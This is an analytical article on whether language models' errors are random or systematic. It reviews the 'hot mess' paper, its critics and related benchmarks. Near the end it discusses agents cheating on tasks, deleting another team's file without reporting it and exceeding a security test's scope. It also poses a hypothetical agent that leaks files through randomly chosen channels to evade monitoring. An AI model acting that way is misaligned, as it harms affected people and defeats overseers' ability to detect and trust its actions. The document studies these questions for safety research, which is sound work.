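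Reasoning length predicted the random share of errors much better than model size did. The team fitted a formula that predicts this share for a group of questions from the model's size and average reasoning length, and length had the stronger effect on both MMLU and GPQA. On GPQA, the plots of random share against reasoning length were nearly the same for all Qwen3 sizes, even though the larger models were more accurate. The larger models reasoned for about as long as the small ones, so differences in length don't hide an effect of size.

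Sohl-Dickstein combines the two results to argue that errors will become more random overall if larger models take on longer tasks, even if size alone has no consistent effect. His argument depends on people giving stronger models harder work. A company that replaces a small model with a large one but keeps the same easy tasks might see the random share of errors fall.

### Could wrong answer keys explain the pattern?

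Mistakes in the answer key could affect comparisons between model sizes too. As a model makes fewer real mistakes, more of its remaining error comes from questions with wrong keys, and the random share falls.

Suppose the answer key is wrong for five of 100 questions, and the model always fails those five. If its pass rate on the other 95 rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the random share of its error drops from 0.59 to 0.16. In a harder group of questions with the same number of errors in the key, a higher pass rate can raise the random share instead.

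| Group | Model | Pass rate on the other 95 questions | Bias², summed over questions | Variance, summed over questions | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Smaller | 0.90 | 5.95 | 8.55 | 0.59 |
| Easy | Larger | 0.99 | 5.01 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Hard | Smaller | 0.40 | 39.20 | 22.80 | 0.37 |
| Hard | Larger | 0.70 | 13.55 | 19.95 | 0.60 |

Wrong answer keys can therefore make the share fall on easy questions and rise on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues did not test this explanation.

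One of their results counts against this explanation, though. In the example, bias² falls by 65% in the hard group but only 16% in the easy group, where the five questions with wrong keys account for most of it. In the real experiment, bias² fell at similar rates in all groups. Those similar rates would make more sense if larger models learned to answer some of the easy-group questions that small models always failed. If the larger model in the example also learned three of those five questions, bias² in the easy group would fall by 66%, and the random share would still drop, to 0.33. A model could learn them if smaller models had simply misunderstood them, but not if the keys were wrong, unless it had memorised the keys.

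Wrong answer keys may therefore contribute to the pattern, but they probably don't explain all of it. The team has published its code and data, so other researchers could remove questions with disputed answers and recalculate the share.

### Could the grouping explain it?

Using the 32-billion-parameter model to sort the questions could also create a difference between model sizes. A model may reason for a long time about a question because it keeps switching between answers. If so, the hardest group will contain many questions on which the 32-billion-parameter model switches, and fewer on which only a smaller model does.

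Suppose two models are equally random. On a test of 100 questions, each model passes 20 questions half the time, always fails 10, and always passes the other 70. We sort the questions by the length of the larger model's reasoning and split them into a short half and a long half. The long half contains 18 of the 20 questions that the larger model passes half the time, but only 10 of the smaller model's 20. The questions each model always fails are split evenly between the halves.

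| Questions | Random share, smaller model | Random share, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Short half | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Long half | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Whole test | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The share seems to fall with size on easy questions and rise on hard ones, even though the two models are equally random overall. The example exaggerates the effect because it assumes that the larger model's reasoning length is unrelated to which questions the smaller model answers inconsistently. In the real experiment, models of different sizes tended to reason longest about the same questions.

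Hägele and colleagues did not test this explanation either. A simple check would be to sort the questions by the reasoning length of the smallest model, or of a model from another family. If the pattern weakened or reversed, the original grouping would be at least partly responsible.

*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the questions could also matter. If questions that need long reasoning have more plausible wrong answers, models of every size would give scattered answers to them. Variance on those questions would then fall slowly as models get larger, as it did in the experiment.

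### The dispute over the results

RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that in most of the experiments the random share of error stayed the same or fell as models grew. He lists a few exceptions, mainly the toy optimiser and Gemma 3 on MMLU and GPQA. He notes that even in Gemma 3, the share fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. He thinks the upward trends in Qwen3 are noise.

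One reader objected to treating the hardest group as an exception, arguing that it was the end of a steady trend. If the effect of size shifts gradually from a clear fall on the easiest questions to a slight rise on the hardest, then still harder questions might show a larger rise. Counting groups would then be misleading, because a test with mostly easy questions will show the random share of errors falling in most groups, while a harder test might show it rising in most. But extending the trend to harder questions assumes that it is real, and the results on the hardest questions, which matter most for this argument, are also the noisiest.

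The reader also pointed to comparisons between commercial models. Random error made up a larger share of Claude Sonnet 4's error than of o3-mini's and o4-mini's on some tasks, and a smaller share on others. On questions about a survival instinct, Claude Opus 4 had a higher random share than Sonnet 4. In response, RobertM softened his original claim that the random share fell with size in almost every experiment. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of size, since models from different companies also differ in their training, and Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 are only one pair.

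In his reply to RobertM, Sohl-Dickstein said the overall direction was difficult to judge. He pointed out that the random share rose in two of the three kinds of evidence in the paper's main figure on size. Larger models had a higher random share in the toy optimiser experiment, and smarter entities ranked as less coherent in his 2023 survey. The Qwen3 results were mixed. He concluded that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less random.

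That conclusion fits the data, but the count of two out of three adds little support. The toy models were tiny networks that made no random choices, and the survey recorded people's opinions. Only the Qwen3 experiment measured how language models' errors change with size, and its results were mixed.

#### Sometimes, often or inconsistently

The wording of the claim varies between the paper and the blog post, and within the paper. In the abstract, Hägele and colleagues write that the effect of size depends on the experiment, but that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". They use "sometimes" in a heading and "often" in the title of the main figure on size, and they conclude only that smarter models are "not consistently more coherent". In the conference abstract, they add that the effect also depends on the task, but keep the phrase about several settings.

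RobertM accepts that the abstract is technically true but calls its emphasis selective. The criticism is fair, because someone who reads only the abstract learns that the random share rises in several settings, but not that it falls on easy questions.

Sohl-Dickstein admitted that parts of the original blog post were sloppy, apologised, and revised it. The current version describes an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and the random share of error, which is a better summary, but a figure caption still includes the word "often".

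The revision made one sentence less accurate. In the original post, the team wrote that making models larger doesn't reliably reduce incoherence on hard problems. The results for the hardest groups of questions support this, although RobertM argued that the paper's evidence contradicts it. The revised sentence drops "on hard problems", so it now seems to cover easy questions too, where incoherence did fall as models got larger.

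### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein's survey came before these experiments, and Hägele and colleagues present it alongside them as separate evidence. Four people each drew up a list, one of machine learning models, one of non-human organisms, one of well-known people and one of human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One person filled two of these 15 roles.

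The instructions for intelligence asked about capability, not about how well an entity uses it. The instructions for coherence contained three questions, which Sohl-Dickstein meant as different ways of asking the same thing:

- How well can the entity's behavior be explained as the pursuit of a single fixed goal?
- How well does its behavior fit a consistent set of goals?
- How far is it from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

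To reduce bias, he did not tell the participants his hypothesis, shuffled the list for each of them, and had separate groups rank the entries by intelligence and by coherence. The entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and this held for living things, organisations and machine learning models alike.

The participants largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, which suggests that they understood the question in different ways. The group was also small, and its members had similar backgrounds. They all knew Sohl-Dickstein and had a PhD or were working towards one, and most had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. He called the survey a pilot experiment and its results suggestive rather than definitive.

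#### What did the participants rank?

The survey did not measure random errors, because nobody repeated a task or compared an entity's average behaviour with a target. In the revised paper, Hägele and colleagues nevertheless reverse the coherence rankings and call the result "error-incoherence", their term for the random share of error. Readers could take this to mean that the survey and the model experiments measured the same thing.

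Critics also argued that the three questions about coherence measure different things. Entities with one simple goal rank higher on the first two, so a thermostat, which only regulates temperature, does well, while Google, which runs many projects, does badly. The third question is about whether an entity's parts work against each other. A large company can have many complicated goals without undermining itself, so it could rank low on the first two questions and high on the third.

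Simple behaviour is also easier to explain. Sohl-Dickstein himself wrote that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but look less so because people understand fewer of a crow's actions.

Choosing well-known organisations may by itself have created a correlation between intelligence and incoherence. Suppose that the two qualities are unrelated, that each organisation is equally likely to be high or low on intelligence and on coherence, and that organisations low on both never become well known. Then all the unintelligent organisations that are well known are coherent, but only half of the intelligent ones are, so a survey of well-known organisations would find that the more intelligent ones are less coherent. This argument doesn't work as well for animals and plants, which don't need to be intelligent or coherent to be well known.

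#### Does less coherence mean less danger?

Sohl-Dickstein concluded from the survey that an AI with superhuman abilities was unlikely to pursue a wrong goal relentlessly. The writer gwern objected that an entity can do great harm without being very coherent. People are less coherent than amoebas by the survey's standard, but they kill amoebas all the time by washing their hands or pouring bleach down a drain. RobertM considers this comment enough to refute Sohl-Dickstein's original argument.

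A list of rankings can't show that smarter systems are safer, because it can't show whether coherence falls fast enough to outweigh the growth in power. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged part of this problem in his original post, where he suggested that an entity's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. If total ability grows tenfold while that fraction halves, effective ability still grows fivefold.

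The survey is therefore a reason to study the question, but it provides almost no evidence about random errors. Sohl-Dickstein himself recommended replacing the rankings with objective measurements, such as how much a model's performance varies with the random seed or with small changes to the task.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the size comparison with the same measure on models released after the summer of 2025. The largest model in the Qwen3 experiment had 32 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether the trends continue in much larger models. Several studies from 2026 compare the consistency of larger and smaller models, but they measure how much results vary, not what share of the error is random.

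Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models, including six sizes of Qwen3, on questions that they had reworded without changing the meaning. They removed the randomness of token choice, so differences in the answers came from the wording. On average over four tests, larger Qwen3 models were more accurate and more consistent. These are the results for GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems:

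| Qwen3 parameters | Average error over all wordings | Questions with inconsistent results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 41.7% | 47.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 22.6% | 31.7% |
| 4 billion | 14.4% | 23.1% |
| 8 billion | 13.0% | 20.8% |
| 14 billion | 11.0% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 16.5% |

Errors fell by 73% from the smallest model to the largest, while the number of questions with inconsistent results fell slightly less, by 65%. The comparison is rough because a question counts as inconsistent whether one wording or half of them produced a different result.

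The trend did not hold everywhere. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-4.1 was right 37% of the time and GPT-4.1 mini 15%, but GPT-4.1's results were inconsistent on 30% of questions, compared with 18% for the mini version. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were often less consistent as agents too, although they were generally better at judging their own chances of success and at coping with changed conditions.

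These results may be compatible if models become less consistent before they become more consistent as they improve. Variance on a pass/fail task is highest at a pass rate of 50% and falls as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. A larger model that sometimes succeeds will therefore be less consistent than a small one that nearly always fails, but if the small model already succeeds half the time, a larger one will usually be more consistent. Larger models could look more consistent on grade-school mathematics and less consistent on obscure facts or difficult agent tasks, even if they are better at all of them.

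Two studies include more recent models. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests how consistently 19 models, including the GPT-5.4 family, convert between numbers and words for probability. Larger models within a family were generally more consistent, but the researchers caution that the study had too few models per family to rule out chance. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), Qwen 3.5-122B's scores varied somewhat more over three runs than those of the much smaller Qwen 3.5-9B. The differences between model families were larger than those between types of task, and the least stable model was MiniMax-M2.5, from another family.

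## Do other studies find that models fail randomly or systematically?

Other researchers have found both random and systematic failures. Some report that a model that fails a question once will probably fail a similar one, and others that agents often fail tasks they have already solved. Both findings can be true of the same model, because it may nearly always pass some tasks, nearly always fail others, and be unpredictable on the rest. The studies also differ in method, as some rerun an identical task, some change the numbers or documents in it, and some give it to another model.

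### Repeated errors on mortgage questions

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models answer loan officers' questions about mortgage applications. The model receives a synthetic bank statement and application form, along with a question such as which deposits count as large. The team made two versions of each question, with different documents but the same intended answer.

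They wanted to know whether a model that fails is guessing or has what they call a consistent false belief. If it is guessing, an error on the first version should not make an error on the second any likelier. They measured this with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(second wrong, if first was wrong) / P(second wrong, if first was right)

The ratio is 1 if the two errors are independent. These are the results for five of the seven models (the other two had ratios of 4.3 and 4.8):

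| Model | Error rate | Second wrong after an error | Second wrong after a success | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.2% | 67.2% | 9.9% | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.6% | 86.1% | 13.1% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.0% | 61.3% | 10.9% | 5.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 67.7% | 86.4% | 28.6% | 3.0 |

Toles and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance.

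A ratio above 1 doesn't establish this, because uneven task difficulty alone can produce one. Suppose a model passes half of its tasks 95% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Ten out of eleven errors then come from the harder half, so a task the model has failed is probably a hard one. A second attempt at the same task fails 46% of the time after an error and 21% of the time after a success, which gives a risk ratio of 2.2. Yet this model has no false beliefs, and it fails no task more than half the time.

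The measured ratios are higher than that, and Gemini's is much higher. Its figures match those of a model that fails a fifth of the questions 93% of the time and the rest 5.5% of the time. So Gemini probably gets some questions wrong almost every time.

The percentage of errors that recur is easier to interpret than the ratio. On pass/fail tasks, error-incoherence is the chance that a failed run would succeed if repeated. If the two versions were reruns of the same question, error-incoherence would be 0.24 for Gemini and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Real reruns would probably repeat more of the errors, because the two versions use different documents, which can make one easier than the other. Mistral has the lowest risk ratio, although a larger share of its errors recur than any other model's, because it also often fails one version after passing the other.

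Pass/fail scores like these don't show whether a model repeats one mistake or makes a different one each time. Most of the questions ask for a list of transactions, and in its error analysis, the team counts any list that isn't exactly right as wrong.

Gemini's mistakes look systematic, though. On an average pass through the test, it included a wrong transaction in about 37 lists and never left out a right one. The team also read the reasoning behind 36 of its wrong lists and found misconceptions such as assuming that all wire transfers are international. They sorted the mistakes by type but didn't report whether the same mistake occurred in both versions of a question. Even so, errors that all go in one direction are good evidence of bias.

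### Rare failures and majority votes

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied three small models' failures on mathematics word problems that models almost always solve. They created about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing the names and numbers.

In three examples, a single value accounted for most of the failures:

- In a problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In one of them, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.
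- In a recipe with a ratio of sugar to water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the number for water was 1. The model converted the cup of water into teaspoons, which the problem did not ask for.
- In a problem about the area of fruit fields, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures occurred when one of the numbers was 35. It repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that failures are systematic, not random. But they ran each version many times, usually took the most common of 16 or 24 answers, and counted a failure only if that answer was wrong. This method excludes most random errors from the count. For example, suppose a model fails 90% of the time on the hardest 1% of versions and 5% of the time on the rest. The hardest versions cause only 15% of the failures in single runs, but practically all of the failures when only the most common of 16 answers is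 scored.

The team saw this effect in its own results, where failures became more concentrated as more runs took part in the vote. The concentration also differed between problems. On a scale where 0 means failures are spread evenly over a variable's values, the most uneven variable scored 0.98 in one of Gemini's problems and 0.21 in another. The study is good evidence that a few inputs cause most of the failures that remain after a vote, but it doesn't measure what share of ordinary failures is random.

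### Agents that succeed once and then fail

Researchers who test agents tend to stress inconsistency. A common measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. For a single task with pass rate p, this is pᵏ, and the score for a whole test is the average of pᵏ over its tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k is the probability of at least one success.)

pass^k became known through τ-bench, a 2024 test of simulated customer service. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, recall that GPT-4o solved 61% of its retail tasks on an average attempt but only 25% eight times in a row. GPT-4o is long out of date, but its scores are a useful example. If it had a 61% chance on every task, it would solve only 2% of them eight times in a row. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the figure would stay at 61%. The actual score lies in between,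 so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

With k = 2, the score has a simple relation to the spread of pass rates:

pass² = (average pass rate)² + variance of the pass rates between tasks

If two agents have the same average pass rate, the one whose pass rates differ more between tasks therefore has the higher pass². The random share of error also follows directly:

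error-incoherence = (pass¹ − pass²) / (1 − pass¹)

The top of the fraction is the average variance, p(1 − p), and the bottom is the average error.

The MortarBench results give rough figures for newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77% of the cases correctly and got both versions right in about 72% of pairs. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 77% and 69%. If all questions were equally hard, each model would get both versions right in only 59% of pairs.

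A low pass^k can come from low accuracy as well as from inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's pass rate on that task, and averaging the scores. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the score depends only on the variance, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. An agent that passes every task 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time both score 0.64, but error-incoherence is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. A low consistency score therefore means that results vary a lot between runs, not that most of the error is random.

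Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored low. On GAIA, one of the team's two tests, tasks have three levels of difficulty, and consistency typically rose or fell steadily with difficulty, depending on the model. The team had thought the medium tasks might be the least consistent, because agents would usually pass the easy ones and fail the hard ones. We would expect the steady trends if the models differ in ability, because harder tasks bring a strong model's pass rate closer to 50%, where results vary most, and push a weak model's further below it.

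These scores therefore neither confirm nor contradict the finding by Hägele and colleagues that when models reason for longer, a larger share of their error is random.

#### Longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in total. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. In the standard harness, average success fell from 76% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. The decline depended on the type of work. When partial credit was given, scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing.

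They also divided the variance of results on the longer tasks by the variance on the shorter ones. This ratio was between 2.37 and 2.60 for the four strongest models and at most 1.26 for the others. They interpret the high ratios as a sign that capable models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on long tasks.

The ratio doesn't support that interpretation, because it uses the variance across tasks, not across repeated runs of the same task. A model that always solves half of the long tasks and never solves the other half has the largest possible variance between tasks, even though it is perfectly consistent.

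Average success also explains most of the ratio, since pass/fail results with an average of m have a variance of m(1 − m). DeepSeek V3 averaged 93.3% on the shorter tasks and 83.2% on the longer ones, which gives a ratio of 2.2, close to the reported 2.49. For Qwen3 32B, the same calculation gives 1.26, the same as the reported ratio. The experiment shows that models fail more often on long tasks, but we can't tell from the ratio whether those failures are more random.

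#### Same tools, different details

Two runs can also reach the same result in different ways. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave 19 office tasks, such as finding a free hour in a calendar, to six older models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model did each task ten times, producing 1,140 records of the tools it used and how it used them. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

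The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order. The tool sequences in two runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The arguments, or the details passed to each tool, such as a date or a search term, had a similarity of only 0.69. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

Only differences in the choice of tools were related to failure. When a model used very similar sequences of tools across its runs of a task, 90% of the runs were correct, compared with 61% when the sequences were less similar. Differences in arguments had no detectable relation to success, and many were harmless, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice", which finds the same contact. A measure of variation in behaviour can therefore greatly overstate the variation in outcomes.

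Yagubyan also found that 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, and suggested that developers monitor those steps. But the runs were short, averaging 1.9 tool calls on easy tasks and 3.0 on hard ones, so there were few later steps where runs could first differ. Rabanser and colleagues used longer tasks and found that agents varied more in the order of their actions than in the types of action they chose.

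### Errors that different models share

Rerunning one model can't show whether other models make the same repeated mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked evenly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

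More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure removes this chance agreement:

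similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated models score 0. More capable models scored higher, so their mistakes had become more alike.

Shared errors show that wrong answers favour particular options, but each model's answer may still vary from run to run. Suppose two models both choose the same tempting wrong option in three quarters of their wrong runs and otherwise pick one of the other two wrong options at random. When both are wrong, they will agree 59% of the time.

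*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) looked for questions that 67 models all get wrong. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and much smaller ones. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems from the mathematics test MATH-500, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs of language models fail together predicted only 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the size of the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that all the models fail some problems for a common reason.

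That reason could be a wrong answer key or a faulty grading program. Chen regraded everything after finding that an earlier grading program had misjudged long-winded answers, which shifted one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. The share of questions that every model failed also depends on the question format. It rose to 12.7% when Chen removed the answer options from GPQA Diamond. With options, a model may guess correctly, and one correct guess keeps a question out of the count.

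Two models from different families can accept the same false claims about as often as two from the same family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read those judgements from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share can change differently from the correlation because it also depends on each model's own error rate.

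These results suggest that a new model from another company would make many of the same systematic errors, and that these errors are not specific to one model's training.

### How one agent can fit all these results

An agent's errors can look random or systematic depending on the measure. Suppose an agent passes 70 tasks 95% of the time, 20 tasks 50% of the time, and 10 tasks 5% of the time. It succeeds in 77% of its runs but solves only 47% of the tasks eight times in a row, which makes it look erratic. Its errors look systematic when it attempts the same task twice, because the second attempt fails 62% of the time after an error and 11% of the time after a success, a risk ratio of 5.4. Its error-incoherence is 0.38, which means that 38% of its error is random and the rest is systematic.

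The published studies differ in the same way, and also in what they varied and which outcomes they counted as the same. None calculated the random share of error. MortarBench's recurrence figures come closest, and suggest that most of the error on its questions is systematic when scored pass/fail.

| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Counted as the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toles and colleagues | Model, question, intended answer | Documents | All wrong answers | 61–86% of errors recurred on the second version |
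| Kim, Gu and colleagues | Model, type of problem | Names and numbers | All wrong results of a vote | One value caused 81–86% of failures in three examples |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Model, task | Only the run | All failures | Low consistency in all 15 models |
| Khanal and colleagues | Model | Task length, run | All failures | Average success fell from 76% to 52% |
| Yagubyan | Model, task | Only the run | Identical tools or arguments | Similarity of 0.87 for tools and 0.69 for arguments |
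| Kim, Garg and colleagues | Question | Model | The same wrong option | 60% agreement when both were wrong, against 33% by chance |
| Chen | Question | Model | All wrong answers | All 67 models failed 5.2% of problems |

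## Does a high share of random errors mean that a model pursues no harmful goal?

A model can have a high share of random errors and still pursue a harmful goal. A high share means that the model's failures on a task vary from run to run, but it doesn't show what the model was doing when it failed. A model that deliberately cheats in one run out of 25 can have the same share as a model that makes an honest mistake equally often.

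Hägele and colleagues don't claim that random errors rule out a harmful goal. Their argument is about which failures to expect from advanced AI, and it has four steps:

1. When tasks need long reasoning or many actions, a larger share of models' errors is random.
2. People will give more capable models longer tasks, and size alone doesn't reliably make errors less random. The failures of future models will therefore tend to be random too.
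3. Random failures don't serve any stable goal, so they will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for.
4. Developers may still train a bad goal into a model by mistake, so research on reward hacking and goal misspecification becomes relatively more important. (Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.)

Critics mostly dispute the third step, the inference that because outcomes vary, no stable goal produced them.

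The paper also draws different recommendations from the argument. The abstract favours research on reward hacking and goal misspecification, while the ethics statement favours preventing unpredictable accidents. Redundancy and independent checks help against accidents but don't fix a badly chosen objective.

### Missing the training objective, or training the wrong one

The fourth step relies on the paper's division of bias into two parts. BIAS_MESA is the model's departure from its training objective, and BIAS_SPEC is that objective's departure from what the developers intended. Suppose a company wants honest answers but trains its model to get high ratings from users. If the model learns to flatter people, the flattery counts as BIAS_SPEC because the model is closely following its training objective.

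BIAS_MESA and BIAS_SPEC can partly cancel. Suppose the developers intend an outcome of 10, the training objective rewards 13, and the model's average outcome is 12. BIAS_MESA is then −1, BIAS_SPEC is 3, and the total bias is 2. If more training raises the average to 13, the model gets better at its training objective but moves further from what its developers wanted, because BIAS_MESA becomes 0 and the total bias grows to 3.

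Hägele and colleagues expect variance and BIAS_MESA to approach zero as models become more capable. Greater capability doesn't correct a flawed objective, so BIAS_SPEC would eventually account for most of the error in models with one. In this example with invented numbers, BIAS_SPEC is 1 if the objective is flawed and 0 if it is sound.

| Capability | BIAS_MESA | Variance | Random share, sound objective | Random share, flawed objective |
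|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| High | 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The same improvements make errors more random under the sound objective and more systematic under the flawed one. Hägele and colleagues believe that their own tasks had sound objectives, so they argue for more research on misspecified goals by elimination, citing signs that another danger may be smaller.

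Measuring BIAS_SPEC is also difficult because researchers need to know the intended outcome. If they use the training objective as the target, reward hacking counts as success. For example, if the target is passing the tests, a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs has no error.

### Five senses of coherence

Part of the dispute comes from different uses of the word "coherence". One of the paper's authors, replying to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team studied. The author agreed that other kinds of coherence also matter for safety, such as how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single run are related. Other commenters used "coherence" to mean pursuing a single goal, and the word can also apply to preferences.

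| Sense of coherence | How a researcher could check it |
|---|---|
| Same errors across runs | Repeat a task and compare the outcomes |
| Consistency within a run | See whether the mistakes in one run are related |
| Few errors overall | Count the errors |
| Pursuit of one goal | See whether one goal predicts behaviour in many different situations |
| Consistent preferences | Offer many pairs of options and look for contradictory choices |

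Error-incoherence measures only the first of these.

Consistency across runs is different from coherence within a run. Suppose an agent picks one of ten harmful goals at random when a run begins, then pursues it skilfully until the run ends. Its behaviour would vary greatly across runs, even though everything it did within each run served one goal. A model that produces the same self-contradictory plan every time would be perfectly consistent across runs but incoherent within each one.

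*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reports that models' preferences become more consistent as models get larger. This is compatible with the mixed results on size and random errors, because a model could have stable preferences about outcomes and still make unpredictable mistakes in pursuing them.

A commenter on the critique also distinguished "absolute coherence", the ability to make many actions or ideas work together, from "relative coherence", which compares how well they work together with how well they could after small rearrangements. A student who memorises new theorems can solve more problems, but may not see how the theorems relate to the rest of mathematics. In that case, the student's ability has grown while relative coherence has fallen. A powerful AI could likewise waste much of its potential and still coordinate more actions or ideas than any person can.

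Another commenter thought the paper repeated a mistake described in a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. The mistake is to define a technical quantity, name it after a familiar human trait, and then announce discoveries about the trait. To avoid this, the team would have to show that what they call incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, behaves like incoherence in the ordinary sense.

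### Systematic errors without a goal

Some systematic errors come from inability. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong, but that doesn't suggest it was pursuing a goal. RobertM's objection to the toy optimiser experiment rests on this point, since bias from inability is weak evidence of whether a capable model would pursue the right goal.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found the distinction between ability and propensity confusing. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and inability can cause such a tendency. He asked whether RobertM meant intention.

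Sohl-Dickstein's definition is consistent, and the cause of an error doesn't matter for measuring it. But the cause matters a great deal for predicting how more capable models will behave, because a model that gets a multiplication wrong will probably stop doing so as it improves, while a model with a harmful goal may become better at achieving it. BIAS_MESA combines both cases, so it could fall because models are learning the right goals or merely because they are learning arithmetic.

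### Random outcomes with a goal

A goal can also produce varied behaviour. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, so a perfect player's moves differ from game to game. A commenter on the critique pointed out that unpredictability helps in many competitive situations, and that variety is also useful in exploration and creative writing.

Whether such behaviour counts as random error depends on what researchers record. Suppose an agent is trying to leak secret files and chooses one of three channels at random, so that security staff can't predict which one to watch. If researchers record only whether the files leaked, every run has the same bad outcome and the random share is 0. If they also record the channel, the share rises to 0.33 under the Brier measure and 0.63 under KL. If the agent instead leaks files in a random 5% of runs to avoid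 detection, the random share is 0.95 even when researchers record only whether the files leaked.

### A share is not an amount

RobertM asked why anyone should feel reassured by a model whose small remaining error is almost all variance. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be much better than the reverse. If such a model pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, he expected the goal to vary between copies and over time, which would make harmful actions less likely to add up to anything larger. He made an exception for models that developers had trained towards a harmful goal, and acknowledged that things could still go wrong in other ways.

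This is a reasonable point about plans that need consistent behaviour across many runs. An agent that plants a weakness in a program on Monday gains little if Tuesday's run repairs it. But some harm takes only one run, such as deleting the last backup or publishing a password. If an agent does something like this in one run out of 1,000 on every task, its random share is 0.999, and a million runs will still produce about 1,000 such acts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a security test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

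Sohl-Dickstein's reply also assumes that varying outcomes come from varying goals. But on a pass/fail score, failures can be rare and unpredictable even if they all serve the same goal.

### Cheating in 4% of runs

Cheating by AI agents is an example of this problem. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. He also describes one of the cases, in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

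The table counts a run as a failure if the agent cheats, and assumes an average cheating rate of 4%. This average doesn't determine what share of the failures is random.

| Where the agent cheats | Random share |
|---|---|
| In 4% of runs in every scenario | 0.96 |
| In 20% of runs in five scenarios, and never in the others | 0.80 |
| In half of the runs in two scenarios, and never in the others | 0.50 |
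| In every run of one scenario, and never in the others | 0 |

Every row has the same number of cheating runs, and each act could be equally purposeful. The random share measures only how well the scenario predicts cheating. Developers could find the problem in the last row by looking at a single scenario, but in the first row they would have to watch all 25.

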